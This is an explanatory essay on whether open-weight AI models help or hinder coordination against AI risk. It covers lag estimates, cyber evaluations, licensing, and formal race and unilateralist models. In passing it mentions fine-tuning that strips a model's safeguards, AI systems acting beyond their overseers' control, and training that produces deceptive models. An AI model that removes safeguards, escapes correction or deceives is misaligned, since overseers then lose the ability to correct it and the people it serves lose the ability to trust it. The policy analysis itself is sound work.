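# Do open-weight AI models make coordinated responses to AI risk easier or harder?

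## What open weights are and what a coordinated response needs

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter. Such models used to be mainly for researchers and enthusiasts. By August 2026 they handled 56 percent of the text on Vercel's AI Gateway, up from less than 10 percent the previous December, according to *海外开源模型重新提速* (褚, 2026). The gateway is a service that passes software developers' requests on to models. AI companies and governments already have to work out how to act together against risks that none of them can handle alone. Publishing a model's weights changes who holds the technology, and so who would have to agree to a coordinated response.

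### Weights, and who keeps them

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, plus a fairly short program that uses them. The program splits text into short pieces called tokens, turns each token into a row of numbers, and multiplies those rows by the weights, layer after layer, to compute a probability for every possible next token. Before training, the weights are random and the output is noise. During training, the model runs over a huge amount of text, and a computer repeatedly adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the correct next token more probable. Later rounds of training favour useful answers and solved problems. Nearly all of the model's abilities end up stored in the weights.

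Weights are expensive to produce but cheap to copy. In October 2026, the US start-up Reflection announced a model called Beam, with 501 billion weights. 褚 reports that Reflection trained it on 23.8 trillion tokens, then used 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for four weeks of further training. At one or two bytes per weight, the model takes up between half a terabyte and one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive.

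The developer of a closed model keeps that file on its own servers. Everyone else sends requests and receives answers through a chat application or an API (an interface that lets other software send the requests). Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's main GPT models work this way. The developer can see each request, refuse it, close the account, or replace the model overnight. Some closed developers let customers adjust a model for their own purposes, but the adjusted copy stays on the developer's machines. There are several steps between this and full openness, and the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes seven of them. The most important step for coordination is the one where the file itself leaves the developer's servers.

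People often call open-weight models "open source", usually wrongly. Source code is what a programmer needs to rebuild a program, and its counterpart in AI is the training code and data. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, asks for both, or for a full account of the data where the law forbids sharing it. Mozilla, in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe the definition requires. Some models are fully open, including the OLMo family from the American institute Ai2 and a national model that a Swiss public consortium released with its weights, data and training code. But Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, classifies the best-known Chinese families, Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM, as open-weight.

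Outsiders who have a model's weights can test what it does, but they can't look up what data it was trained on. If a developer says it filtered dangerous biology out of the training data, they have to take its word for it or rely on indirect tests.

### What a download allows

The simplest use of downloaded weights is to run the model, which requires enough hardware. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Meta designed its Muse Glimmer models to run on a laptop. Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters according to Tech Policy Press, is too large for a home computer, but a company or university can rent machines that run it.

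A user can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small amount of new data to change its behaviour. Bengio and colleagues mention under-resourced minority languages, legal drafting and medical note-taking as uses. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's safeguards, the measures that stop it from giving dangerous help. A model's tendency to refuse certain requests comes from training and is stored in its weights, so more training on different examples can overwrite it.

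Distillation is training one model on a large number of a stronger model's answers, which passes on some of the stronger model's ability at much lower cost. A closed developer can at least try to spot a customer who is collecting answers in bulk, but nobody is in a position to do so when a person runs the stronger model on their own machine. Anthropic and OpenAI each published a statement on defences against distillation in the autumn of 2026, and *Podcast #21* (Lambert, 2026) links to both.

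Finally, the user can pass the weights on, altered or not, usually through a model hub, a website that stores and distributes them. The best-known hub, Hugging Face, holds more than 3 million public models, and developers have built over 170,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen alone, according to *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

Licences put some legal limits on how people use open weights. DeepSeek uses the MIT licence, which permits nearly anything, including resale. Kimi K3 requires hosting businesses with revenue above $20 million to sign a separate agreement, and Meta's Muse has an acceptable use policy. Lambert notes that courts have tested few of these terms. Licences also deter only people who worry about being sued.

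### Who publishes weights at the end of 2026

The strongest open-weight developers are Chinese: DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi), Zhipu (GLM), MiniMax, and the phone maker Xiaomi (MiMo). Moonshot recently released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the largest open model in the world according to People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026). *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put it 93 days behind the closed frontier on December 3. France has Mistral. The United States has Meta (Muse), Nvidia (Nemotron), Thinking Machines (Inkling), Reflection (Beam), and Arcee AI (Trinity-Large). Amazon joined them on December 1 with Ergo, which Lambert considers the best American open-weight model in a while, though it scores below Kimi K3.1 Pro. OpenAI and Google publish the weights of some smaller models, gpt-oss and Gemma,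 and keep their strongest ones closed. Most of the American open models above 100 billion parameters that appeared in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones, according to a Hugging Face survey reported by the Chinese outlet 腾讯科技 in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*.

Companies can have commercial reasons to give away the weights of models that were expensive to build. Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, points out that publishing the weights lets the model spread on other companies' machines. Nvidia sells chips and Amazon rents out computers, so both gain when good models are cheap and plentiful. A developer with such motives will take them into account when asked to withhold its weights.

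### The two positions

Those who think open weights make coordination harder argue that each release adds people who can run and alter the model. The Centre for Future Generations argues in *Beyond the binary* that nobody can contain a model after its release or keep others from bypassing its safeguards. An agreement among developers then covers only some of the people who have the capability.

Those who think open weights help argue that anyone can inspect an open model, so rivals, regulators and the public depend less on what the developer chooses to tell them. They also argue that openness prevents a few people or companies from controlling a powerful technology, a case Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made in an essay in August 2026.

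The dispute over open models is several years old. In December 2023, Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, argued that open models distribute power. In July 2024, Bateman, Baer and colleagues thought the conflict between the camps was receding, as they wrote in *Beyond Open vs. Closed*. That looks premature now. By September 2026, according to Mozilla, Washington had debated a ban on open weights and decided against it. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, offers a plausible explanation for why the dispute persists. The effects of open models are often ambiguous or hard to measure, so people fall back on whichever concern they already put first. Someone worried about bioterrorism and someone worried about monopoly can disagree about the same release while agreeing on the facts, so it helps to say which danger a response is meant to address.

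### Three kinds of risk

Misuse is harm that a person or group does with a model's help, for example by breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Anyone who can run a sufficiently capable model could misuse it, so an open release directly affects the risk of misuse.

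Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it and they cannot correct or stop it. The concern is mostly about the most capable systems, which only organisations with very large amounts of compute (the processing power, mostly specialised chips, that training requires) can build. If the few companies at the frontier are the ones that need to agree, the number of people who have downloaded an older model may matter little. But an open-weight developer close enough behind to overtake those companies once they pause would matter a good deal.

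Rivalry between states is a separate problem, because governments may rush AI development or cut corners on safety when each fears what the other will do with a lead. They also treat each other's models as threats. In October 2026, the US Department of Homeland Security restricted DeepSeek and its models in federal civilian procurement, and China's commerce ministry proposed that developers get approval before sharing frontier models abroad. But Brand and Lambert (2026) note in *Latest open artifacts (#25)* that the Chinese draft foresees automatic approval for open-source technology. Open weights may change what each government knows about the other's models and what it has to offer, though they don't add governments to the negotiations. Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that if both countries produced frontier open-weight models, their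 commitments would be comparable and an agreement would be easier to reach.

Whether open weights help or hinder a coordinated response can therefore differ from one risk to another. They may well make it much harder to coordinate against misuse while making it easier for the United States and China to agree on a safety standard.

### What acting together would involve

A coordinated response is action that several companies or governments take together against a shared risk. It can take quite different forms:

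- A shared safeguard, where developers submit to the same test or build in the same protection. The US government's voluntary safety review of new models is an attempt at one, but MacCarthy (2026) reports that it apparently leaves out open-weight models, both Chinese and American.
- A slowdown, where the leading developers agree to train or release more capable models less quickly. An open letter of July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, and a two-part essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, take up this idea. Lambert lists both among the links for his December podcast.
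- A treaty, where governments bind themselves to limits or standards. The mutual standards that Hedlin wants between the United States and China could take this form. He compares sharing safety methods with China to the American decision to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union.
- A joint reaction to an incident, where companies and authorities warn each other and close the same hole at about the same time. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers supplies one piece of this, since its signatories promise to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The signatories that Bengio and colleagues name include Mistral, OpenAI and Google, but no Chinese developer.

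All four need identifiable actors, reasons for those actors to take part, a way to observe what they do, a way to enforce what they agreed, and enough time to act.

Suppose that ten developers want to keep their models from helping anyone make a pathogen, and agree to remove certain biology texts from their training data. They first have to identify one another and find out whether any other developer is at work. They may also need help from other organisations. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and civil society together, points out that the organisations that adapt models, host them and build applications on them tend to be overlooked, even though they help to spread models and can help to prevent harm.

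Each of the ten then needs a reason to go along. Filtering can remove some of a model's useful knowledge of biology, and a company that filters while a competitor sells the unfiltered version loses customers and prevents very little. Even a willing member will want to know whether the other nine kept their word, so somebody has to be able to check the training data, or at least how the finished models behave. Somebody also has to be able to act against a member that cheats, such as by withholding chips, taking the model off a hub or imposing a fine.

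All of this has to happen before a model with the dangerous knowledge is widely available. Negotiations take months or years, so if an eleventh developer can match the ten within a few months and publish the weights, the agreement may be out of date by the time the ten sign it.

The following sections discuss these requirements in turn, starting with the actors and their number. Enforcement has more than one section because its means are so different: control over chips, cloud services and hubs; rules that apply before release; and agreements between states.

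## How many actors can reach dangerous capability

The number of actors who must comply with an agreement depends on which capability it covers. About ten organisations can train a model close to the frontier. Many more can run or modify a very large model that one of those ten has released the weights of, and anyone with a good laptop can run a small one.

### Who can train, host or run a model

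Lambert counts four substantive closed providers in his newsletter, Interconnects. Open models have more providers, but only 23 of the 324 open models in *How far behind is open-source AI?* beat every open model before them. The four key open-weight releases for 2026 that Lambert lists in his October lecture come from two companies, Zhipu (three versions of GLM) and Moonshot (Kimi K3). Adding DeepSeek, Alibaba and Amazon, and perhaps Meta or MiniMax, brings the total to about ten developers, open and closed. This total is rough because it depends on how close to the frontier a developer has to be.

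The largest open models need several servers to run, but anyone with some money, including a criminal group, can rent these by the hour. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion weights. To save memory, users often round each weight to 4 bits, or half a byte, which slightly reduces accuracy. The model then takes up 1.4 terabytes. A common type of data-centre chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it takes at least 18 chips just to hold the model. The model also needs working memory for the text it is processing, which grows with the length of the text and the number of simultaneous users. These chips usually come eight to a server, so the practical minimum is three servers, with 24 chips in total.

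Retraining all of Kimi K3's weights would take far more hardware than running the model. The computer has to store the current correction for every weight and a running record of earlier ones, and a standard recipe uses about 16 bytes per weight. That comes to 45 terabytes, which takes 560 chips to hold. Most people who fine-tune large models avoid this by freezing the original weights and training a small set of added ones, which needs little more hardware than running the model.

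There is no good count of the organisations that host or fine-tune models of this size. Users don't have to rent chips at all, because hosting companies sell access by the token. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had models attack a simulated company network, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. At the developers' list prices, a full attempt cost an estimated $46 with Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

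Small models need none of this. One of Alibaba's Qwen3.6 models has 27 billion weights, which take up 13.5 gigabytes at 4 bits each and fit in the memory of a good laptop. Small models are weaker, but they improve quickly. *Open-weight models*, by the research institute Epoch AI, lists the institute's August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year or less. If that still holds, a gaming computer can now run a model roughly as capable as the best closed models of late 2025.

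Probably millions of people run small models, though nobody can count them. The 3 million public models on Hugging Face, and the 170,000 built on Qwen, are a poor measure of that number because one person can upload dozens of models, and many uploads are the same model rounded to different numbers of bits. These figures also leave out people who download a model and alter it without publishing the result.

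### How far open models are behind

A short list of near-frontier developers is useful only if the open-weight developers on it are close to the frontier, and estimates of their lag range from about six weeks to ten months. Estimates differ even for a single model, Kimi K3. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) estimated that it was about one and a half months behind when it was announced in July, based on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a weighted average of around ten benchmarks, and about five months behind based on Epoch AI's index. Raschka used the Artificial Analysis Progress Index and got 95 days.

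Epoch's index, the Epoch Capabilities Index or ECI, treats a model's ability as a single hidden number that has to explain its results on many benchmarks at once. Each benchmark gets a difficulty *d*, which is the ability a model needs to score 50 percent, and a slope *a*, which describes how sharply scores rise around that point. A model with ability *C* should then score

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − d)))

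A computer searches for the values of *C*, *a* and *d* that best fit all the known results. The method can therefore compare models that never took the same tests, and nobody has to decide by hand how much each test should count.

Epoch AI estimated the general lag with this index in October 2025 and again in May 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a cybersecurity-only version of the index. AISI ran its own hacking tests. Another comparison used 17 separate benchmarks and measured the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open model passing the same score. The scores were usually set five percentage points apart.

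| Measurement | Ability | Counted from | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | Average for leading open models | 3 months, about 7 points |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Average since January 2026 | 4 months, 8 points |
| 17 benchmarks, about May 2026 | General | Release of the open model | 8 to 10 months on private tests, 4 to 6 on public ones |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | Release of the open model | 4 to 7 months |
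| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Release of Kimi K3.1 Pro, or December 3 | 64 days, or 93 |

Results differ most between public and private tests. Questions from public benchmarks can end up in the training data, by accident or otherwise, and developers can also train their models on similar tasks. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) presumes that the leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than their American rivals, to appear right behind them, though he thinks it would be naive to attribute their results to that alone. But he names two tests on which open models are very far behind, WeirdML and ARC-AGI-2, and both were among the private tests in the 17-benchmark comparison.

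The private figure could be somewhat too high. Owners of private tests often run open Chinese models through third-party hosts to keep the questions from the developers, and some hosts slightly degrade the models' performance. OpenAI also had access to some of the questions in FrontierMath, another private test, which may have inflated closed models' scores. Still, the private figure is probably the better guide to performance on unfamiliar work.

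Some of the other differences come from how researchers count the gap. Barry counted back from October for the open model GLM-5.3, although Zhipu had released it in August. Counting from the release date, as AISI does, would make his figure roughly two months shorter. The choice of closed model also matters when an open model scores between two of them. Kimi K3's estimated ECI score fell between those of GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, so scaling01 could report a gap of 5.3 or 4.4 months, depending on which of the two was used. When researchers use the same starting and end points, their figures agree well. Raschka and the 17-benchmark comparison both put DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, 130 days behind.

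Estimates differ on whether the gap between open and closed models is growing or shrinking. In the 17-benchmark comparison, the gap was smallest around the release of R1 and has grown since. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, found that the gap peaked at nearly ten months in December 2024 and then shrank to between two and three and a half months. AISI found that the gap in cyber capabilities had also narrowed, after standing at 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. These findings don't support a general claim that open models are catching up or falling behind.

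### Points, months and models nobody has seen

How many months a gap in ECI points represents depends on how fast the frontier is moving and which company's models one follows. In May, Epoch AI equated 8 points with four months, and also with the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. In July, scaling01 estimated that Anthropic was gaining 25 points a year and OpenAI about 14. At those rates, gaining 8 points would take Anthropic just under four months and OpenAI nearly seven.

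The gap was five points on September 1, and Mozilla notes that it resets with every release cycle. A strong open release can close much of it in a day, and the time lag then grows daily until the next one.

An average can also hide whether a model has crossed a particular threshold. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. The most serious thing an attacker can do with such a flaw is run any code they like on the victim's machine. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 never managed this, while the best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In the simulated company network, which had no active defenders, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for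 the strongest American models, although it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

Zhipu released GLM-5.3 a month later. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model can build complete exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) on its own. In April, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview as the first model with that ability. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu. But Lambert, who thinks people exaggerated the danger of open models, also accepts in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) that GLM-5.3 crossed the threshold. On Epoch's cyber index, GLM-5.3 scores 160, against 165 for Mythos Preview and 171 for the best closed models in October, though *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) warns that some of the scores come from only a few tests.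 So within about a month, open-weight developers went from no full exploits in one demanding test to roughly the level of Mythos Preview, while the measured lag stayed at several months.

All of these lags are measured from a closed model's release, but developers have their models earlier than that. For example, Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, according to scaling01. The company announced the model on April 7 and gave it only to selected defenders. The public first got a comparable model on June 9 with Claude Fable 5, which scored 160 on the ECI against an estimated 161 for Mythos Preview.

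Raschka counts from Fable 5's public availability, which puts the release of Amazon's Ergo 175 days behind. Counting from February 24 instead makes the gap 280 days, or about nine months. That may be slightly too long, since the February version may not have been identical to the one Anthropic announced. The earlier date matters most to a group of companies considering a slowdown, because they need to know how far ahead they are. The date defenders got access is more relevant to someone protecting a hospital network.

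All the estimates in the table also give only the age of the closed models that today's open ones have matched, and matching today's closed models may take longer. In July scaling01 projected that Chinese models would reach the level of Mythos Preview around March 2027, eleven months after its announcement, or in late December if Moonshot or Zhipu kept up its own pace. That now looks a bit slow, because Kimi K3.1 Pro was already ahead of Fable 5 on Raschka's index when its weights came out on November 4, seven months after Mythos Preview was announced, though scaling01 used a different index.

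### Do the few who train still decide?

Millions of downloads are less alarming than they may seem because nearly all of those users depend on a handful of firms. If Moonshot, Zhipu, DeepSeek, Alibaba and a few others stopped publishing models, users would keep the ones they have but would get no stronger ones. Limited compute also constrains those firms. Since 2022, about 72 percent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

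The compute shortage keeps out fewer developers than one might expect, because catching up takes much less compute than leading. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10^24 operations and OpenAI trained GPT-5 with 6.6 × 10^25, about eleven times as many, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on the ECI to GPT-5's 150, well within the margin of error. If one chip sustains 400 trillion operations a second, 2,000 chips could train a model like Kimi K2.5 in twelve weeks. Many companies and most sizable governments could get 2,000 chips. The experiments, the data and the people are harder to get, which is probably why there are only ten such developers.

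Open developers may also depend on closed models through distillation. Anthropic has repeatedly said that it traced large-scale copying of its models' answers to Chinese developers, and the US government has made similar accusations. scaling01 thinks that some of the Chinese models' ability must come from this, but that nobody outside knows how much. On the Artificial Analysis index, Chinese developers have improved faster than American ones since about the autumn of 2025, despite having less compute. Large-scale distillation could explain this, but so could training for a well-known index or the fact that it is easier to follow than to lead, and scaling01 doesn't regard the faster improvement as strong evidence of distillation.

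Lambert thinks distillation gets too much attention and that practice environments matter more in current training. These are tasks, such as repairing a program, with an automatic check on whether the model succeeded. The leading American companies pay very large sums for new environments, and their followers, often in China, buy them later at a steep discount. He expects Chinese developers to keep up on any benchmark for which someone can build a similar environment. He is more doubtful that they will keep up in fields such as law, accounting and healthcare, where the data is more private.

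In both accounts the followers benefit from the leaders, but the accounts have different implications for a slowdown. A model that learns mainly from a stronger model's answers tends to level off near the stronger model's ability, so if the leading companies paused, developers who rely on distillation would probably stall soon after catching up. Practice environments have no such ceiling, because the automatic check does not depend on a stronger model. A developer that can buy or build them could keep improving past the paused companies, though more slowly if the American companies were no longer paying for new ones. Lambert knows the training methods well and his account seems more likely, which makes it less likely that a pause among the leaders would hold everyone else back.

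### A handful or thousands

If only the very best systems are hard to control, then only a handful of actors could cause a loss of control. These are the four closed providers and the few open developers that could overtake them during a pause. If a good but not leading model can also do serious damage when left running unattended, the count must include everyone who runs one.

Misuse requires only a model that is good enough for the task. Researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users had received the fixes. They did this for six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000 each, which at least thousands of groups can afford. Lambert is right that an exploit is only one step, since the attacker still has to get Firefox users to visit a prepared website. Far fewer people will use the model to cause harm than could run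 it, but nobody can identify them in advance.

None of the measurements in the table covers biology, and AISI warns against generalizing from its cyber results to other abilities. It is therefore unclear whether far fewer people could get real help from an open model with a pathogen than with hacking.

The number of actors who must cooperate depends as much on timing as on the type of risk. Until a developer publishes a model, about ten organisations can address even misuse by filtering the training data, testing the result and deciding whether to release the weights. Once a capable model is out, any measure that depends on users' cooperation has to reach thousands of them, most of them unknown. Open developers are therefore far more important than their market share suggests, because a single release can raise the number of actors from about ten to thousands.

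## How the number of actors changes the incentive to cooperate

A larger group is harder to hold to an agreement because it is more likely to include someone who will break it, and because each member may become more eager to break it if others might. Open-weight releases are relevant to both problems, since they add people who can act on their own and may change how much a developer gains from being first.

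### One release is enough

Even a group of well-meaning actors can take a step that most of them oppose. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explained why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). Suppose that any of several research groups could publish a dangerous discovery on its own. Each estimates whether publication would do more good than harm, and the estimates differ. The most optimistic group then decides for all of them, and it is also the one most likely to have underestimated the harm.

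If each of *n* actors releases a model with probability *p*, and they decide independently, the probability of at least one release is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If *p* is 5 percent, this comes to 23 percent for 5 actors, 40 percent for the ten or so developers near the frontier, 64 percent for 20 actors and over 99 percent for 100.

Real developers' decisions are correlated, because they see many of the same test results and answer to a small number of governments. If twenty developers always made the same decision, the chance of a release would stay at 5 percent. Developers also react to each other. Once one has published a model, releasing a similarly capable one adds little risk, so the next developer has less reason to hold back.

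The formula also uses the same *p* for every actor. If nineteen developers never publish and the twentieth always does, the average *p* is still 5 percent, but a release is certain. This is closer to the present situation, in which Moonshot and Zhipu routinely publish strong models and Anthropic keeps its own closed. Who the likely publishers are therefore matters more than how many developers there are.

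Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggested that each actor should ask what the group would decide, for example by majority vote, and follow that decision. This could help a developer that has misjudged the danger, but it would do little about one that publishes because its business depends on doing so.

### A race with more teams

The unilateralist's curse takes each actor's willingness to act as given. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) examines how rivals change that willingness.

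"Racing to the Precipice" models *n* teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A large μ means skill matters more than willingness to take risks.

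A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that the teams know each other's capabilities and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the runner-up can win only by going below *s* − Δ. Winning is then worth at most *s* − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The runner-up therefore does better by undercutting if *s* is greater than Δ/*e*. The leader chooses Δ/*e*, the highest level at which the runner-up gains nothing by undercutting, or complete safety if its lead is larger than *e*. With maximum enmity (*e* = 1) and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the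 risk of disaster is 80 percent.

If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses *c*/(1 + *e*(*n* − 1)). If it doesn't know even that, it chooses μ/(*ne*). Both values stop at 1. Averaging over all possible capabilities, with enmity at its maximum, gives these risks of disaster:

| What teams know | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 5, two teams | μ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
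| Nothing | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Own capability | 67% | 83% | 5% | 17% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 19% | 39% |

Extra teams raise the risk in nearly all of these cases, partly because the best two tend to be closer in capability. Knowledge about capability raises it too, since a team that knows the race is close knows that a small cut in safety could win it. According to *Racing to the Precipice*, extra teams "can" increase the danger, but they don't always do so when enmity is low. With enmity (*e*) at 0.1, μ at 1 and each team knowing only its own capability, going from two teams to three lowers the risk from 39 to 37.5 percent. The best of three teams is more capable on average than the best of two, so it can take more precautions and still win, and the rivalry is too weak to cancel this out.

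The finding about information depends on teams choosing once, without being able to respond to each other. In the real world, a company that learns of a rival's progress can also slow down in return for the rival doing the same. The model leaves out people who only use an AI system that someone else built. An open release that gave a million people a coding assistant but let only one more company join the race would raise *n* by one.

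### What Bostrom expected of openness

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom applied similar reasoning to developers who publish their code and research. If everyone has the same algorithms, competitors differ mainly in computing power and data, so the race becomes tighter. A developer in a tight race can't pause without risking its position. Bostrom imagined an AI that needs six more months of safety work after the rest of it is finished. A team that did this work might lose the lead to a less careful one. It also couldn't stay competitive if it adopted a safety measure that made its AI a hundred times slower. A large enough pool of competitors would probably contain at least one team willing to proceed without adequate safeguards.

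Bostrom was writing about source code and scientific ideas. Open weights do less to equalise developers, because they usually come without the training data and code, and because the strongest open models come from developers who trail the closed leaders. His argument therefore applies better to the trailing developers, who can build on each other's releases, than to the leaders. It would apply to the leaders too if one of them released the weights of its best model.

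Some people hope that many AI systems of similar strength would keep each other in check, so that no single failure could do extreme damage. Bostrom doubted this, partly because systems built from the same template might share the same flaw. That worry has become more concrete now that many American open models are adaptations of Chinese ones. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) also finds a problem with similarity. In its economic model, firms are more likely to rush deployment when their technologies are more alike. The model can also produce the opposite result, in which firms wait too long because each wants to learn from the others' experiments.

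Bostrom also expected openness to reduce the chance of a "singleton", his term for a world with one coordinated decision-making body at the top that can settle major global problems. A singleton could be a small group's dictatorship or an arrangement in which many people share power. He thought robust global coordination might be easier to reach if only a few actors had advanced AI at first. But he also saw a possible benefit of openness, since it would make a small group less likely to take control of the future.

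### When one success is enough

Bostrom wanted such coordination because he thought attack might someday become much easier than defence. His example is a microorganism that is cheap to engineer and prohibitively expensive to protect against. If many independent actors can make it, somebody eventually will, perhaps by accident.

Economists call this a weakest-link problem, because the least careful actor determines the outcome for everyone. The term comes from a 1983 paper by Jack Hirshleifer, who contrasted it with a best-shot problem, in which the most successful actor determines the outcome. Keeping instructions for a pathogen out of circulation is a weakest-link problem, whereas discovering a vaccine is closer to a best-shot one.

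Under the formula for the unilateralist's curse, adding actors makes helpful discoveries more likely as well as dangerous releases. If twenty teams each have an independent 5 percent chance of finding a serious flaw in a widely used AI model, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one finds it. Open weights allow far more people to look for flaws and work on safeguards, including people whom a closed developer would never have hired or given access.

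But a solution that one actor finds protects everyone only if everyone adopts it. The Firefox exploits that Epoch AI's researchers built threatened only users who hadn't yet received an existing fix. Finding that fix was a best-shot problem, but getting it installed everywhere was a weakest-link problem. The same is true of a better safeguard for an open model, because it doesn't change the copies that people have already downloaded. Open weights therefore help most with knowledge that is useful as soon as one person has it, such as a warning that a certain training method produces deceptive models.

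### Does openness shrink the prize?

Openness may also make races less dangerous. If competitors can download a nearly equal model a few months later, a developer gains less from coming first and has less reason to cut corners on safety.

If openness lowers the stakes, it lowers enmity in the race model, since a team loses less when someone else wins. But openness may also narrow the lead. When the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, so halving both leaves safety unchanged. Openness makes the leader safer only if it reduces enmity by a larger proportion than it reduces the lead.

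Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source?*, built what they believe is the first model of the AI race in which teams choose whether to open their models. Each team *i* ends up at the position

μᵢ = dᵢ + δᵢaᵢ + Σ Δⱼᵢaⱼ

where *dᵢ* is the position it reaches through its own work, and *aᵢ* runs from 0 for closed to 1 for fully open. Open weights are somewhere in between. When a team opens its model, it gains δᵢ from outside contributions and a better reputation. The sum adds what it gains from each other team *j* that opens. A team's payoff is its own position minus that of its best competitor.

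Suppose a leader is at 100 and a follower is at 90. If the follower opens its model, it might gain 3 while the leader gains 1, which shrinks the gap from 10 to 8. If the leader opens its model instead, it might also gain 3, but the follower could gain 5. That would also shrink the gap to 8, so the leader stays closed. This matches current practice quite well, since open releases come mainly from developers who trail.

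It doesn't show that openness makes the race less intense, though. Teams in the model don't choose a level of safety, and the prize can't shrink. Each additional unit of a team's own progress raises its payoff by one unit, regardless of which teams have opened their models. Mladenovic and colleagues also count total scientific progress as the social good, so by their measure faster development is always an improvement.

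Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, comes closer to testing the argument. His labs divide their compute between customers, safety research and research on more capable models. A lab that does more capability research finishes earlier, which improves its odds of winning a commercial prize but leaves less time to learn how to make AI safe. A catastrophe at one lab ruins them all. Each lab accepts another month of delay only if that month reduces the total hazard by at least

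Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here *N* is the number of labs and *r* is the monthly rate at which they discount the future. κ measures how strongly finishing earlier improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value. If one rule set the same speed for all labs, they would accept the delay for a reduction of just *r*. The first term exceeds *r* because each lab counts only its own share of the hazard it causes. The second term arises because a lab that speeds up lowers its rivals' odds of winning.

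With three labs, the threshold is 8.3 percent a month, compared with 0.25 percent under a common rule. Gan set up the model so that three racing labs would finish in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, a figure he took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. The chance of catastrophe is then 53 percent with two labs and 81 percent with four or five, but 6 percent under a common rule, with development taking 69 months. These numbers depend heavily on the scenario. When Gan assumed a 25 percent chance of catastrophe for the race instead, the gap between racing and a common rule shrank from 69 percentage points to 21.

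In this model, cutting the prize from 50 to 25 percent of the industry's value reduces the risk from 75 to 49 percent. Ideal openness, in which every lab publishes every finding immediately, reduces it even more. A lab that speeds up then brings the finish forward for everyone without improving its own odds. It also has to weigh the whole hazard against the time saved, as someone setting a common rule for all labs would. The labs therefore slow to the coordinated pace without any agreement.

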